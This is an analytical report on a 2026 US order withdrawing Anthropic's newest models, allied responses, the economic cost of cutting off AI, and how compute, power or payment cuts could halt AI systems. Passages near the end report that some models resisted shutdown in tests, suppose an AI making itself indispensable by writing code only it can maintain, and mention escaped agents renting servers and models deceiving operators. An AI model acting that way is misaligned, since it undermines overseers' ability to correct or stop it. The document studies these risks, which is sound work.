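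Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). It seems unlikely that a hospital could have come to depend on a model within three days. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper by two University of Surrey researchers, says that some businesses had already built the models into their work and had to stop in the middle of tasks, but it doesn't estimate the damage.

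It is also unclear how much security teams lost. Few allies can have had Mythos 5 to lose, although Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allies whose cyber capabilities the withdrawal had stunted. Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, recalls in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) that foreign diplomats had complained even before the order that Project Glasswing was at first open only to Americans. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 organisations had been using an earlier model, Mythos Preview, since April and had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. They presumably kept that model, since Anthropic said the order affected only the two new ones. If so, they went without the newer version's improvements for two or three weeks.

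There is also no good estimate of what Anthropic lost. *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, from Weiss Ratings' investment newsletter, points out that revenue figures taken two and a half months apart can't isolate the effect of a nineteen-day suspension. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, modelled the effect on Anthropic's value. Its pessimistic estimate was about 627 billion dollars during the ban and rose towards 720 billion afterwards, while its central estimate stayed near 1.1 trillion. These forecasts of what investors might pay suggest that the ban mainly increased the risk of a low valuation.

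The loss was probably small for most customers, because they had used Fable 5 for only three days and could go back to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous model for general use. Suppose a software team fixes 100 bugs a week with Opus 4.8 and 110 with Fable 5. Over nineteen days without Fable 5, it fixes about 27 fewer. If the team had lost every Claude model and could fix only 60 a week, it would have fixed about 136 fewer. Companies whose software switched automatically to the newest model were most at risk, since they could have come to rely on Fable 5 without deciding to.

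Some of the disruption continued after the models returned. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic gave Fable 5 a stricter safety filter, which more often mistakes harmless coding requests for dangerous ones. Opus 4.8 handles these requests instead of Fable 5.

### What the government got in return

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed what Anthropic had agreed to do. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, summarises the commitments:

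- look for security risks and deal with them without waiting for the government to ask
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

In its announcement, Anthropic said it would let government officials test models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before a wide release. It said it would tell the government about serious ways around its safeguards and share the fixes for testing. It also promised to provide staff and computing time for joint research and to work on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

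Anthropic would probably have made several of these promises anyway. It had already been testing models with the government before release for nearly two years. On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump had signed an order that set up a voluntary scheme for AI companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days early. The clearest gains were the stricter filter and the link between Anthropic's promises and its freedom to sell.

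Lutnick made that link explicit in the letter. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw it, report that the department may bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The first condition is so broad that the government could reimpose the controls even if Anthropic kept every promise.

### Threat, safety measure or retreat

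The order of 12 June does not look like a failed threat that was then carried out. No official is publicly known to have threatened export controls beforehand, although the administration had made requests that Anthropic refused. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. The letter also gave no details of the security concern, and a target can't comply with a demand it doesn't understand. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the government was attacking Anthropic in particular or being extremely cautious about national security.

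The government described the order as a safety measure. Lutnick said he worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Switching the models off removed that risk whether or not Anthropic changed anything, and the controls ended after the company fixed the reported weakness. Anthropic replied that weaker models that stayed on sale, including some from other companies, could do everything the report had described. If that is right, the order did little for security, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. The lack of a formal review by other agencies weakened the government's case. The head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

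There are also signs that the government retreated. It first relaxed the order after fourteen days, slightly faster than in the Rusal case, and by July customers had almost everything they had before. Allies, customers and much of the AI industry had complained. But the first relief went only to American organisations, which would be surprising if foreign governments had forced Lutnick to relax the order. He also kept all the power he had used.

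The order is best understood as a safety measure that turned into a bargain. Once the models were withdrawn, Anthropic had a reason to offer something for their return, especially because it was preparing to go public. It also had reason to expect that an agreement would end the controls. In the Pentagon dispute it did not, because Hegseth had called that decision final. The clearest threat in the episode comes from the settlement, because Anthropic now knows what the government wants and what may happen if it refuses. The threat is fairly credible because the government has already carried it out once.

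But the government acted three days after release, when withdrawing a model causes little disruption because hardly anyone has reorganised their work around it. The episode provides little evidence that the government would switch off a model that American companies had used for a year, or every Claude model at once.

On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was limiting its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners. It may have complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic, or because it wanted the new voluntary scheme to work.

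### The demonstration to other countries

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June withdrawal demonstrated a risk of depending on foreign AI that had until then been theoretical. European ministries could no longer assume that the United States would never cut off its allies. An American official could withdraw a model by letter, without notice, published criteria or, at first, any exception for friendly countries. Customers usually had no claim under their contracts, because Anthropic was obeying the law. Buying the model through a large cloud company didn't help, because the order applied to the model's supplier.

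They compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. That possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia and China built or revived systems too, and together the alternatives cost tens of billions of dollars.

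The comparison supports Woodward and Rogoyski's claim that assurances between allies are never fully credible, but AI may be much harder to duplicate. They cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model has grown 3.5 times a year since 2020. A country that spent ten years building an equivalent of today's best model would be far behind when it finished. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts of power, while a single cluster for training leading models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

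They therefore advise most countries not to try, and instead to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and keep a fallback they can run themselves. For the fallback, a government would download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained numbers that make it work, and run it in domestic data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that these data centres would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The model would be weaker than the best American ones, but no foreign government could switch it off.

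Even this plan has a weakness, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese and China could stop its companies from publishing new ones. In July there were also reports that the United States was considering limits on access to Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend storing a copy of a model in advance. A stored copy can't be withdrawn, though it will gradually become outdated.

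They also consider the objection that June was an aberration, since access returned within weeks. They reply that governments tend to reuse tools they have shown to work. This prediction is reasonable but rests on one case. It showed that the United States can cut off its allies, but the damage from a long cut-off is still theoretical.

### How allied governments responded

G7 leaders met in France within days of the order. Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) described allies who felt unsettled and left out. The European Commission accepted that powerful models could justify restrictions but objected to discrimination against trusted partners. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" in a post quoted in The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

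To regain access, the allies discussed a scheme under which "trusted partners", either countries or companies, could use the restricted models. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that this was in America's own interest because nobody would buy American AI that might stop at any moment, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The Next Web reported in *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* that the talks were exploratory and produced no agreement at the summit.

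Allies also talked about relying less on American AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). German Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted close coordination with Washington but said Europe also had to catch up, according to The National (2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore.

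The European Union had already published its plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order. The plan aims for 422 billion euros of investment over ten years, but the Commission had not settled where the money would come from. Only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. The order gave supporters of the plan a better argument, but it provided no money for data centres.

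If allies do find other suppliers, the United States will suffer losses that did not show up in June. Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led European customers to look for alternatives to American technology companies. The Obama administration changed its surveillance rules and disclosed more about the programs, but the distrust lasted, and the European Union's highest court has since struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry expects the withdrawal of Fable 5 to do similar damage to American AI exports, which the Trump administration says it wants to promote.

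CEPA, a think tank, says that European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere, including to Chinese open-weight models. Those models are also cheaper, so some customers would have switched anyway. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton business school, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to reduce their dependence over time. The allies would then lose less by ignoring a later American threat to cut them off.

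## How the loss changes as an economy relies more on AI

The cut-offs so far did less economic damage than many people feared. Germany's economy didn't collapse when it lost Russian gas, Jefferson's embargo cost Americans about 5 per cent of a year's output, and most users of Fable 5 could go back to an older model. But gas made up only about 1 per cent of Germany's costs, and customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days. Cutting off AI could do far more damage if it did a large part of an economy's work.

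### The gas formula applied to AI

The production function from the German gas case also works for AI services, with E as the supply of AI that remains after a cut and a as AI's cost share. Nobody knows the elasticity of substitution between AI and other inputs, such as human labour, so the 0.5 used here is an assumption. It is set ten times higher than the 0.05 used for gas because people can do much of what AI does, though more slowly.

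At an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents in the formula equal −1, and it simplifies to

Y = 1/(a/E + 1 − a)

Suppose AI makes up 10 per cent of costs and its supply falls by 80 per cent, so that E is 0.2. Dividing 0.1 by 0.2 gives 0.5, and adding 0.9 gives 1.4. Output therefore falls to 1/1.4, or 0.71, of its normal level, a loss of 29 per cent. The same cut reduces output by about 4 per cent if AI's share of costs is 1 per cent, and by 55 per cent if the share is 30 per cent.

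These losses last only as long as the cutoff. Losing 29 per cent of output for a month costs 2.4 per cent of a year's output, which is within the range that *What If?* gave for a German gas embargo. A two-month cutoff would cost about as much as Jefferson's fourteen-month embargo.

The loss from a total cut is harder to calculate. As E approaches zero, a/E grows without limit. For every elasticity below 1, the formula therefore implies that output would fall to nothing if the last AI service stopped, even in an economy that spent almost nothing on AI. That is wrong for today's economies, which managed without ChatGPT until the end of 2022.

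The formula goes wrong because it assumes the lost AI work is left undone. In practice, people and older software would take over some of it, so E has to include this fallback work. If the fallback does a fifth of the AI's work, a total cut has the same effect as an 80 per cent cut with no fallback. The table shows how much output an economy loses when its AI stops completely, again at an elasticity of 0.5.

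| AI's cost share | Fallback does 80 per cent of the work | 50 per cent | 20 per cent | 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 1 per cent | 4 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 2 per cent | 9 per cent | 29 per cent | 66 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 7 per cent | 23 per cent | 55 per cent | 85 per cent |

An economy that spends heavily on AI but has a good fallback loses 7 per cent, while one that spends a thirtieth as much but has hardly any fallback loses 16 per cent. The true losses would be somewhat higher where the fallback is human labour, because people who take over the AI's work have to leave other jobs undone.

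A low cost share doesn't prove that an economy relies little on AI, either. Suppose AI becomes so cheap that the economy with a 10 per cent share uses ten times as much of it. According to the formula, output rises by about 10 per cent, while AI's share of costs falls to 1.1 per cent because the price has dropped so far. If the fallback can still do only a fifth of the work AI originally did, losing AI now reduces output by 35 per cent instead of 29.

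### How much businesses rely on AI now

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In early October 2026, 24.6 per cent said yes, up from 17.3 per cent in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In health care and social assistance, the figure rose from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent. Large companies use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the bureau's data by size and found a rate of 40.7 per cent among businesses with at least 250 employees. (Older figures are not comparable, because until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI in producing goods and services.)

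A second survey found that AI use was more widespread but very light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

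The number of AI users is a weak measure of reliance, because a bakery that drafts its menu with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer whose AI agents settle claims. A more useful measure is whether the people who did the work before are still there, and most seem to be. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in a Census supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 per cent of businesses said AI had not changed how many people they employed, 2.3 per cent said it had increased the number and 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it. Two thirds of the businesses that used AI used it mainly to help workers with their tasks, according to The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper.

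If most businesses had lost AI at the start of 2026, the same staff could have done the work a little more slowly. But most of the year's growth in adoption came later, and some functions have changed more than the average. Programmers hand whole tasks to agents, and the Pentagon had built Claude into the software it used to choose targets. In Tabarrok's figures, at least 92 per cent of businesses in every sector except information reported no change in employment.

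Spending on AI is harder to measure. In an economy of about 30 trillion dollars, roughly the size of the American one, AI services would reach a cost share of 1 per cent if customers paid 300 billion dollars a year for them. Investment is already larger. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than 10 trillion dollars on data centres and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6 per cent of its output each year (凤凰网, *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局*, 2026). This money pays for capacity, so it doesn't measure how much AI people use. But investors can earn it back only if customers eventually pay for AI on a similar scale, so they are betting that AI's cost share will rise to several per cent.

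Forecasts of what AI will add to output also give a rough idea of what an economy could lose. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over three years. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), writes in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026) that AI could raise global growth by about half a percentage point a year for a decade, which adds up to about 5 per cent. If AI then stopped and everyone immediately went back to working as they did before, the world would lose about that 5 per cent. It would lose more if people could no longer work in the old ways.

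### Lost skills, empty posts and unread code

The best-known evidence that people lose skills comes from a study of colonoscopies in Poland (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four centres had introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but their doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. Each of the nineteen doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

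If AI caused the whole decline, a few months of part-time use lowered these doctors' detection rate by about a fifth. But the study was observational, so the two groups of patients may have differed. The centres also carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in all, and busier doctors may have missed more. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than before AI was introduced, so something other than lost skill may have lowered detection in both groups. The study also doesn't show how quickly doctors recover once they work without AI again, which would matter as much as the initial decline in a long cut-off.

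Younger workers may never learn the skill at all, and a beginner would probably take longer to learn it than an out-of-practice doctor would take to recover it. In a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The programmers with AI then averaged 50 per cent on a test, while the others averaged 67 per cent. The test came right after a single short session, so it does not show what happens over a career.

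The fallback can also shrink before AI does any of the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this anticipatory disinvestment. If students expect AI to translate contracts in five years, fewer will train as legal translators now, and companies will have less reason to teach them. The resulting shortage gives companies another reason to use AI. Georgieva cites IMF research on Asia and the Pacific that found employers' demand for workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 10 per cent. Other things affect hiring too, so this doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

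A company can lose its fallback this way without dismissing anyone. Suppose an insurance office has 100 people who can settle claims by hand, and each year five leave and nobody replaces them. After eight years, 60 remain. The office's spending on AI may not have changed much during that time, and a survey of layoffs would show none.

If AI agents write so much software that no person understands how it works, a cut-off could seem to do little harm at first, because the programs would keep running without the agents. But nobody would be able to fix them when they broke. If 2 per cent of a company's programs need a repair each month and nobody can make it, about 22 per cent will have failed after a year. The damage would grow until programmers had learned to read the code, whereas in the German gas crisis time mostly helped, because people found other suppliers and ways to save gas. Nobody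 knows how much software is already in this condition, and programmers have long had to maintain code whose authors left years ago.

### When another model can take over

Human fallbacks may be getting worse, but the supply of other AI models has improved. The Pentagon replaced Claude with its competitors' models, and Fable 5's users could use Opus 4.8 instead. Open-weight models are another fallback.

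This makes a large difference if the sender wants to cut off only one company. Suppose one company does 40 per cent of an economy's AI work, and its rivals can pick up three quarters of that work within a month. The total supply of AI then falls by only 10 per cent. With a cost share of 30 per cent and an elasticity of 0.5, output falls by about 3 per cent during that month, and by less as the rivals expand. Even an economy that runs largely on AI could withstand this loss if the rivals have enough spare computing power.

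Other models help much less when the sender wants to stop AI in general. A power cut stops every model in the building, and even open-weight models need chips and electricity. Rival models may also share the fault that led to the cut-off. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures can become correlated when essential institutions depend on the same models, infrastructure or decision systems. If a government discovered that all the leading models could deceive their operators in the same way, switching suppliers would not solve the problem.

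When a model is cut off, an older version may be the best fallback, if it is too weak to be dangerous but still useful. Rapid progress makes each year's fallback more capable than the last, but companies also reorganise their work around what the newest model can do. A law firm that lets AI manage whole cases can't run them on a model that only drafts letters, and the people who used to manage the cases may have left.

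The decay of human fallbacks therefore weakens the threat to stop all AI much more than the threat to drop one company.

### Whether switching off becomes unaffordable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think this decay will go very far. They argue that competition pushes even reluctant managers to adopt AI, because companies that don't let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that do. Business then moves faster than people can follow, and companies need still more AI to keep up. People lose the skills to take back control, and their livelihoods come to depend on automated processes.

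As an economy relies more on AI, Hendrycks and colleagues write, "the cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive". They compare AI to the power grid, which a country can't shut off without immense cost. Armed forces are also under pressure to keep AI, because a military without it would lose to one with it. In this account, people hand over control in a series of small decisions, each of which saves time or money, so nobody has to seize it.

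Kulveit and colleagues worry less about how to cut off AI than about whether people who want to do so will still have enough influence. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. About 60 per cent of American output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of output. If AI does the work instead, less income goes to workers, and a state that taxes AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies that profit can use their money to influence the rules. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

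Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes and boycotts to become less effective. If consumers provide 70 per cent of a company's revenue and a tenth of them stop buying, the company loses 7 per cent of its revenue. If consumers provide only 20 per cent, and businesses run by AI provide the rest, the same boycott costs it 2 per cent. In terms of the tax office example, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a rising cost c to whoever orders the cut, while Kulveit and colleagues also give reasons why the chance q that the cut works may fall.

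Both arguments describe mechanisms but don't estimate how strong they are or how soon they will matter. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress may be interrupted, because the chip factories and power grids that AI relies on also need a functioning economy and state.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect some threats to stay credible. They think states will deter one another from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage such projects, for example with cyberattacks on data centres. A rival state can easily make this threat because it doesn't rely on the project it would destroy. Cutting off AI becomes too damaging mainly for the economy that uses it.

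The best-known reply is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between what AI can do and how fast people put it to use. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the spread of AI to be similarly limited by how fast people can adapt, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect a growing number of people to work on supervising AI.

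The low usage in Yotzov and colleagues' survey fits this view, and so does the IMF's October 2026 outlook. According to 中国证券报's summary of the outlook, *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), studies find that AI greatly speeds up particular tasks but has so far had a limited effect on whole economies. However, the share of American businesses that use AI grew by about two fifths in eleven months, and surveys of the recent past are a poor guide to a technology whose abilities change so quickly.

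Slow adoption doesn't refute the claim that switching off AI will become prohibitive. Electricity spread slowly, and today no rich country could do without it for a month. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, people have more time to preserve a fallback, but they still have to decide to do it. Their view of supervision challenges the claim more seriously. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to those that don't. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, many companies will keep employing people who understand the work because doing so is profitable.

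Several observations could help to decide between the two views:

| What to observe | Switching off is becoming unaffordable if | It remains affordable if |
|---|---|---|
| The price of AI doubles | Customers use almost as much as before | Customers use about 30 per cent less |
| An office works for a week without AI | Most of its work stops | It finishes most tasks, but late |
| Hiring of beginners in exposed occupations | It keeps falling | It recovers, or beginners train as supervisors |
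| Companies with close human oversight | They lose customers to companies without it | They keep their customers |
| A large customer changes models | It needs longer each time | It needs less time each time |

The first row gives a way to measure the elasticity. At 0.5, doubling the price of AI relative to other inputs reduces the amount of AI used per unit of those inputs by 29 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent in the gas example. The measurement would work only if prices rose for a reason unrelated to demand, such as a shortage of chips, and the result would apply only to moderate changes. Companies tend to give up their least important uses first, so a 30 per cent reduction is weak evidence of whether they could give up the rest.

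The evidence so far supports the optimists about 2026, when most businesses still have people who can do the work without AI, but it gives little reason for confidence about 2035. By then, the student in Oh and colleagues' diary study who had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT will be in the middle of her career.

### The money invested in AI

In November 2026 Georgieva told CNBC that the world economy was "standing on one leg, on the AI leg", and that a wobble could cause financial trouble (Wilkins, 2026, *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*). She was worried about investment and debt, and did not mean that offices and factories could no longer work without AI. A cut-off could cause financial losses and also halt work that depends on AI.

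One of Georgieva's concerns was circular financing. Suppose a cloud company invests 10 billion dollars in an AI developer, which spends 8 billion of it renting the cloud company's data centres. The cloud company's sales go up, but the money was originally its own, and both companies are in trouble if outside customers don't appear. The IMF puts such financing at just over a trillion dollars, about two thirds of it debt, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026). Georgieva called the total relatively small but fast-growing.

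Ordinary lenders are exposed as well. The share of investment-grade bonds issued by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, rose from less than 1 per cent to 10 per cent in two years. Investors worldwide also own shares in American companies. *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports an October speech in which Georgieva warned that these holdings could turn disappointing earnings into "a far-reaching shock".

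In the IMF's worst case, investors lose faith in AI's profits and American share prices fall by 20 per cent. World output is 1.1 per cent below its expected level by 2028, and American output is 1.8 per cent lower, according to 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026). The scenario doesn't include a cut-off, but a broad one would give investors a strong reason to lose faith. Georgieva lists disturbing incidents with frontier models, the most capable ones, among the events that could damage confidence. An incident that persuaded a government to stop a model might therefore already have started a fall in share prices, and the cut-off would add to it.

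Loss of services and financial loss can occur separately. If every customer of a failed AI company moves to a rival overnight, the economy loses no services, but the company's lenders may lose billions. If a free open-weight model stops working, many people may lose a service they need without anyone defaulting on a loan.

The losses also fall on different people. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) names South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand among the countries that gain from supplying AI hardware. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80 per cent higher than a year earlier. A Korean chip worker who has never used the AI could therefore lose a job because of an American cut-off. These countries would probably lobby against a cut-off, as the European governments did over Rusal.

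Services stop when the cut-off takes effect, but share prices can fall as soon as investors hear a believable threat. A government that threatens a broad cut-off may therefore cause part of the loss in its own economy even if the target gives in, so it might prefer to negotiate in private or make no threat.

Financial exposure to AI already seems large compared with most businesses' reliance on AI services. A government that stopped all AI in 2026 might do the economy more lasting harm through its effect on investors than through lost work. Lost work could become the greater harm over the next decade if companies pay off their debts while their customers forget how to work without AI. IMF chief Georgieva saw no major AI market correction as of 19 November, but expected "perhaps a little bit more", according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026).

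### Who gains from deeper reliance

AI companies profit from customers who can't easily leave, because a customer that would need six months to switch will accept a higher price than one that could switch tomorrow. Companies have this motive even if they have no plan to escape regulation, and software companies tried to keep their customers in similar ways long before AI. Reliance also gave Anthropic some bargaining power with the Pentagon, because Anthropic was first on the classified networks. But there is no public evidence that Anthropic or any other developer has made customers dependent to protect itself from a cut-off.

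The claim that AI systems themselves gain is more speculative. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that continuing to operate can help a system with almost any task, even if survival is not one of its goals. A system that could plan far enough ahead might then make itself hard to replace, for instance by writing code that only it could maintain. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Some models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, but quietly making a customer dependent over several years is very different, and there is no publicly known case of it.

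Selection could have a similar effect without any planning. If a company tries ten AI tools and after two years drops the ones that are easy to remove, the remaining tools will tend to be those that many other things depend on. This is also a conjecture, but companies could check it by recording why they kept each tool.

Being indispensable is not always an advantage for a company. People depend on electricity and water suppliers more than on almost any other business, so governments regulate their prices, inspect their equipment and can put a failing supplier under new management without interrupting service.

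## Cutting compute, power or payments without stopping everything else

AI systems share their suppliers with hospitals, banks and shops, so a cut-off can hurt businesses that don't use AI at all. How many it hurts depends on which resource the sender cuts and how precisely it can aim. In rough terms:

| What the sender cuts | Who can do it | How soon the AI stops | What else stops | How to undo it |
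|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model or one account | Operator or cloud company | Minutes to hours | Services built on that model | Restore access |
| All computing at a site | Cloud company | Minutes | Unrelated apps, shops and banks | Restart everything, which can take a day |
| Power | Utility or grid operator | Minutes, or days if the site has generators | Everything in the building | Reconnect, then restart everything |
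| Payments | Customers, banks, card networks, governments | Weeks to months | The operator's other products | Resume payments, unless the operator has gone bankrupt |

### Compute

The operator can usually stop a model fastest, because it controls the software that passes users' requests to the chips. It can turn away one customer or all of them. If the operator refuses, the cloud company that rents it the chips can close its account. In January 2021, Amazon did this with about a day's notice to Parler, a social network where users had posted violent threats around the time of the attack on the US Capitol. Parler was offline for around five weeks, and Amazon's other customers were unaffected.

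An accident at the same company shows what happens when a whole site fails. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, a fault in Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, deleted the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia. Many other AWS services relied on it and failed too. The outage disrupted Snapchat, the payment app Venmo, Ring doorbells, Lloyds Bank in Britain and the AI search company Perplexity. Amazon restored the address within three hours, but customers could not reliably start new servers until the following afternoon. CyberCube, a company that models cyber risks for insurers, estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million.

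A government that ordered Amazon to shut down the Virginia site to stop one AI company would cause similar damage. It would rarely need to, because the specialised chips that run large models mostly sit in their own racks or buildings, which Amazon could switch off while leaving the databases running. The outage therefore indicates how much damage a badly aimed cut could do. But it also shows that engineers may not know in advance which systems depend on which, since some of the companies whose services failed probably didn't know they relied on a database in Virginia.

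Chip manufacturers and export authorities have the slowest form of control over compute, since chips that are already installed keep working for years. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested building a faster control into the chips. Hall explains in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that each chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. A government could then stop particular chips without stopping everything else in the building, but everything could fail at once if the messages stopped by accident. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates controls built into chips as low in readiness, meaning that they lack even working prototypes.

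### Power

A utility can disconnect a data centre in minutes if it has the right switches and the legal authority. Cutting the power to stop a dangerous model could also take offline a hospital's records stored in the same data centre, although many of the largest AI data centres run little besides AI.

Texas has prepared for such cuts, though its aim is to manage power shortages. In 2021 a winter storm left millions of Texans without electricity and killed more than 200 people. In 2025 the state passed Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), which covers sites that draw at least 75 megawatts, enough for 15,000 homes or more. With some exceptions for critical industry, sites that connect to the grid after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when a shortage forces it to start blackouts. The grid operator can also pay large customers to use less in an emergency, with at least a day's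 notice.

Many data centres have backup generators. Under SB 6, the grid operator can tell a large site with enough backup generation either to use less electricity or to switch to its generators. Both options help the grid equally, but switching to generators doesn't help someone who wants to stop an AI system, because the generators keep it running.

Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts and has backup generators that can supply 60, with fuel for two days. If the utility disconnects it, batteries carry the load for the few minutes the generators take to start. The operator then chooses which 60 per cent of its computing to keep, and it may well keep the model the government wanted to stop. To prevent this, the government would also have to block fuel deliveries or order the operator not to run the model. If it can enforce that order, it doesn't need to cut the power. Some AI data centres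 also burn gas in their own power plants, so the utility has little to disconnect.

A sudden power cut to data centres can endanger the grid's other customers. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to backup power at the same time. The grid then had 1,500 megawatts more than it needed, and its operators had to reduce generation quickly to keep the voltage under control. A planned disconnection would therefore have to happen in steps, unless the danger from the AI were greater than the danger to the grid.

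Cutting power is most useful as a last resort, when the operator won't cooperate or has lost control. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut is technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable"), but that cutting power worldwide would be almost impossible.

### Payments

When a customer's payment fails, the operator loses income, but the model keeps running for as long as the operator can pay for the servers or its suppliers will wait for payment.

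If an operator spends $1 billion a month and has $6 billion in the bank, it can run for six months without income. A government can shorten that time by freezing the operator's accounts, but then the operator can't pay its staff, including the people who keep its models safe. A cloud company that has invested in the operator may also let its bills go unpaid rather than see it collapse.

In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which published secret government documents. WikiLeaks said it lost 95 per cent of its income, yet it kept publishing for another ten months before suspending that work to raise money. An AI operator has far higher running costs, so it might give in sooner.

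When the money runs short, the operator decides what to close. It has good reason to keep its most profitable model, which may be the one the sender objects to. Cutting payments is therefore a poor way to stop a particular system, but a reasonable way to put pressure on a company, because customers have time to find alternatives while the company's savings run down.

Money matters more directly to an AI agent that has escaped its owner's control and needs to rent servers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and websites for hiring freelancers. These checks would inconvenience honest customers but not interrupt any service they already use.

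### Emergency powers proposed in 2026

A company may not want to stop its model even if it can do so in minutes. Vermeer points out that a shutdown harms a company's operations and competitive position, which discourages companies from using a kill switch even where it is easy to build. Several legislators have therefore proposed letting governments order shutdowns.

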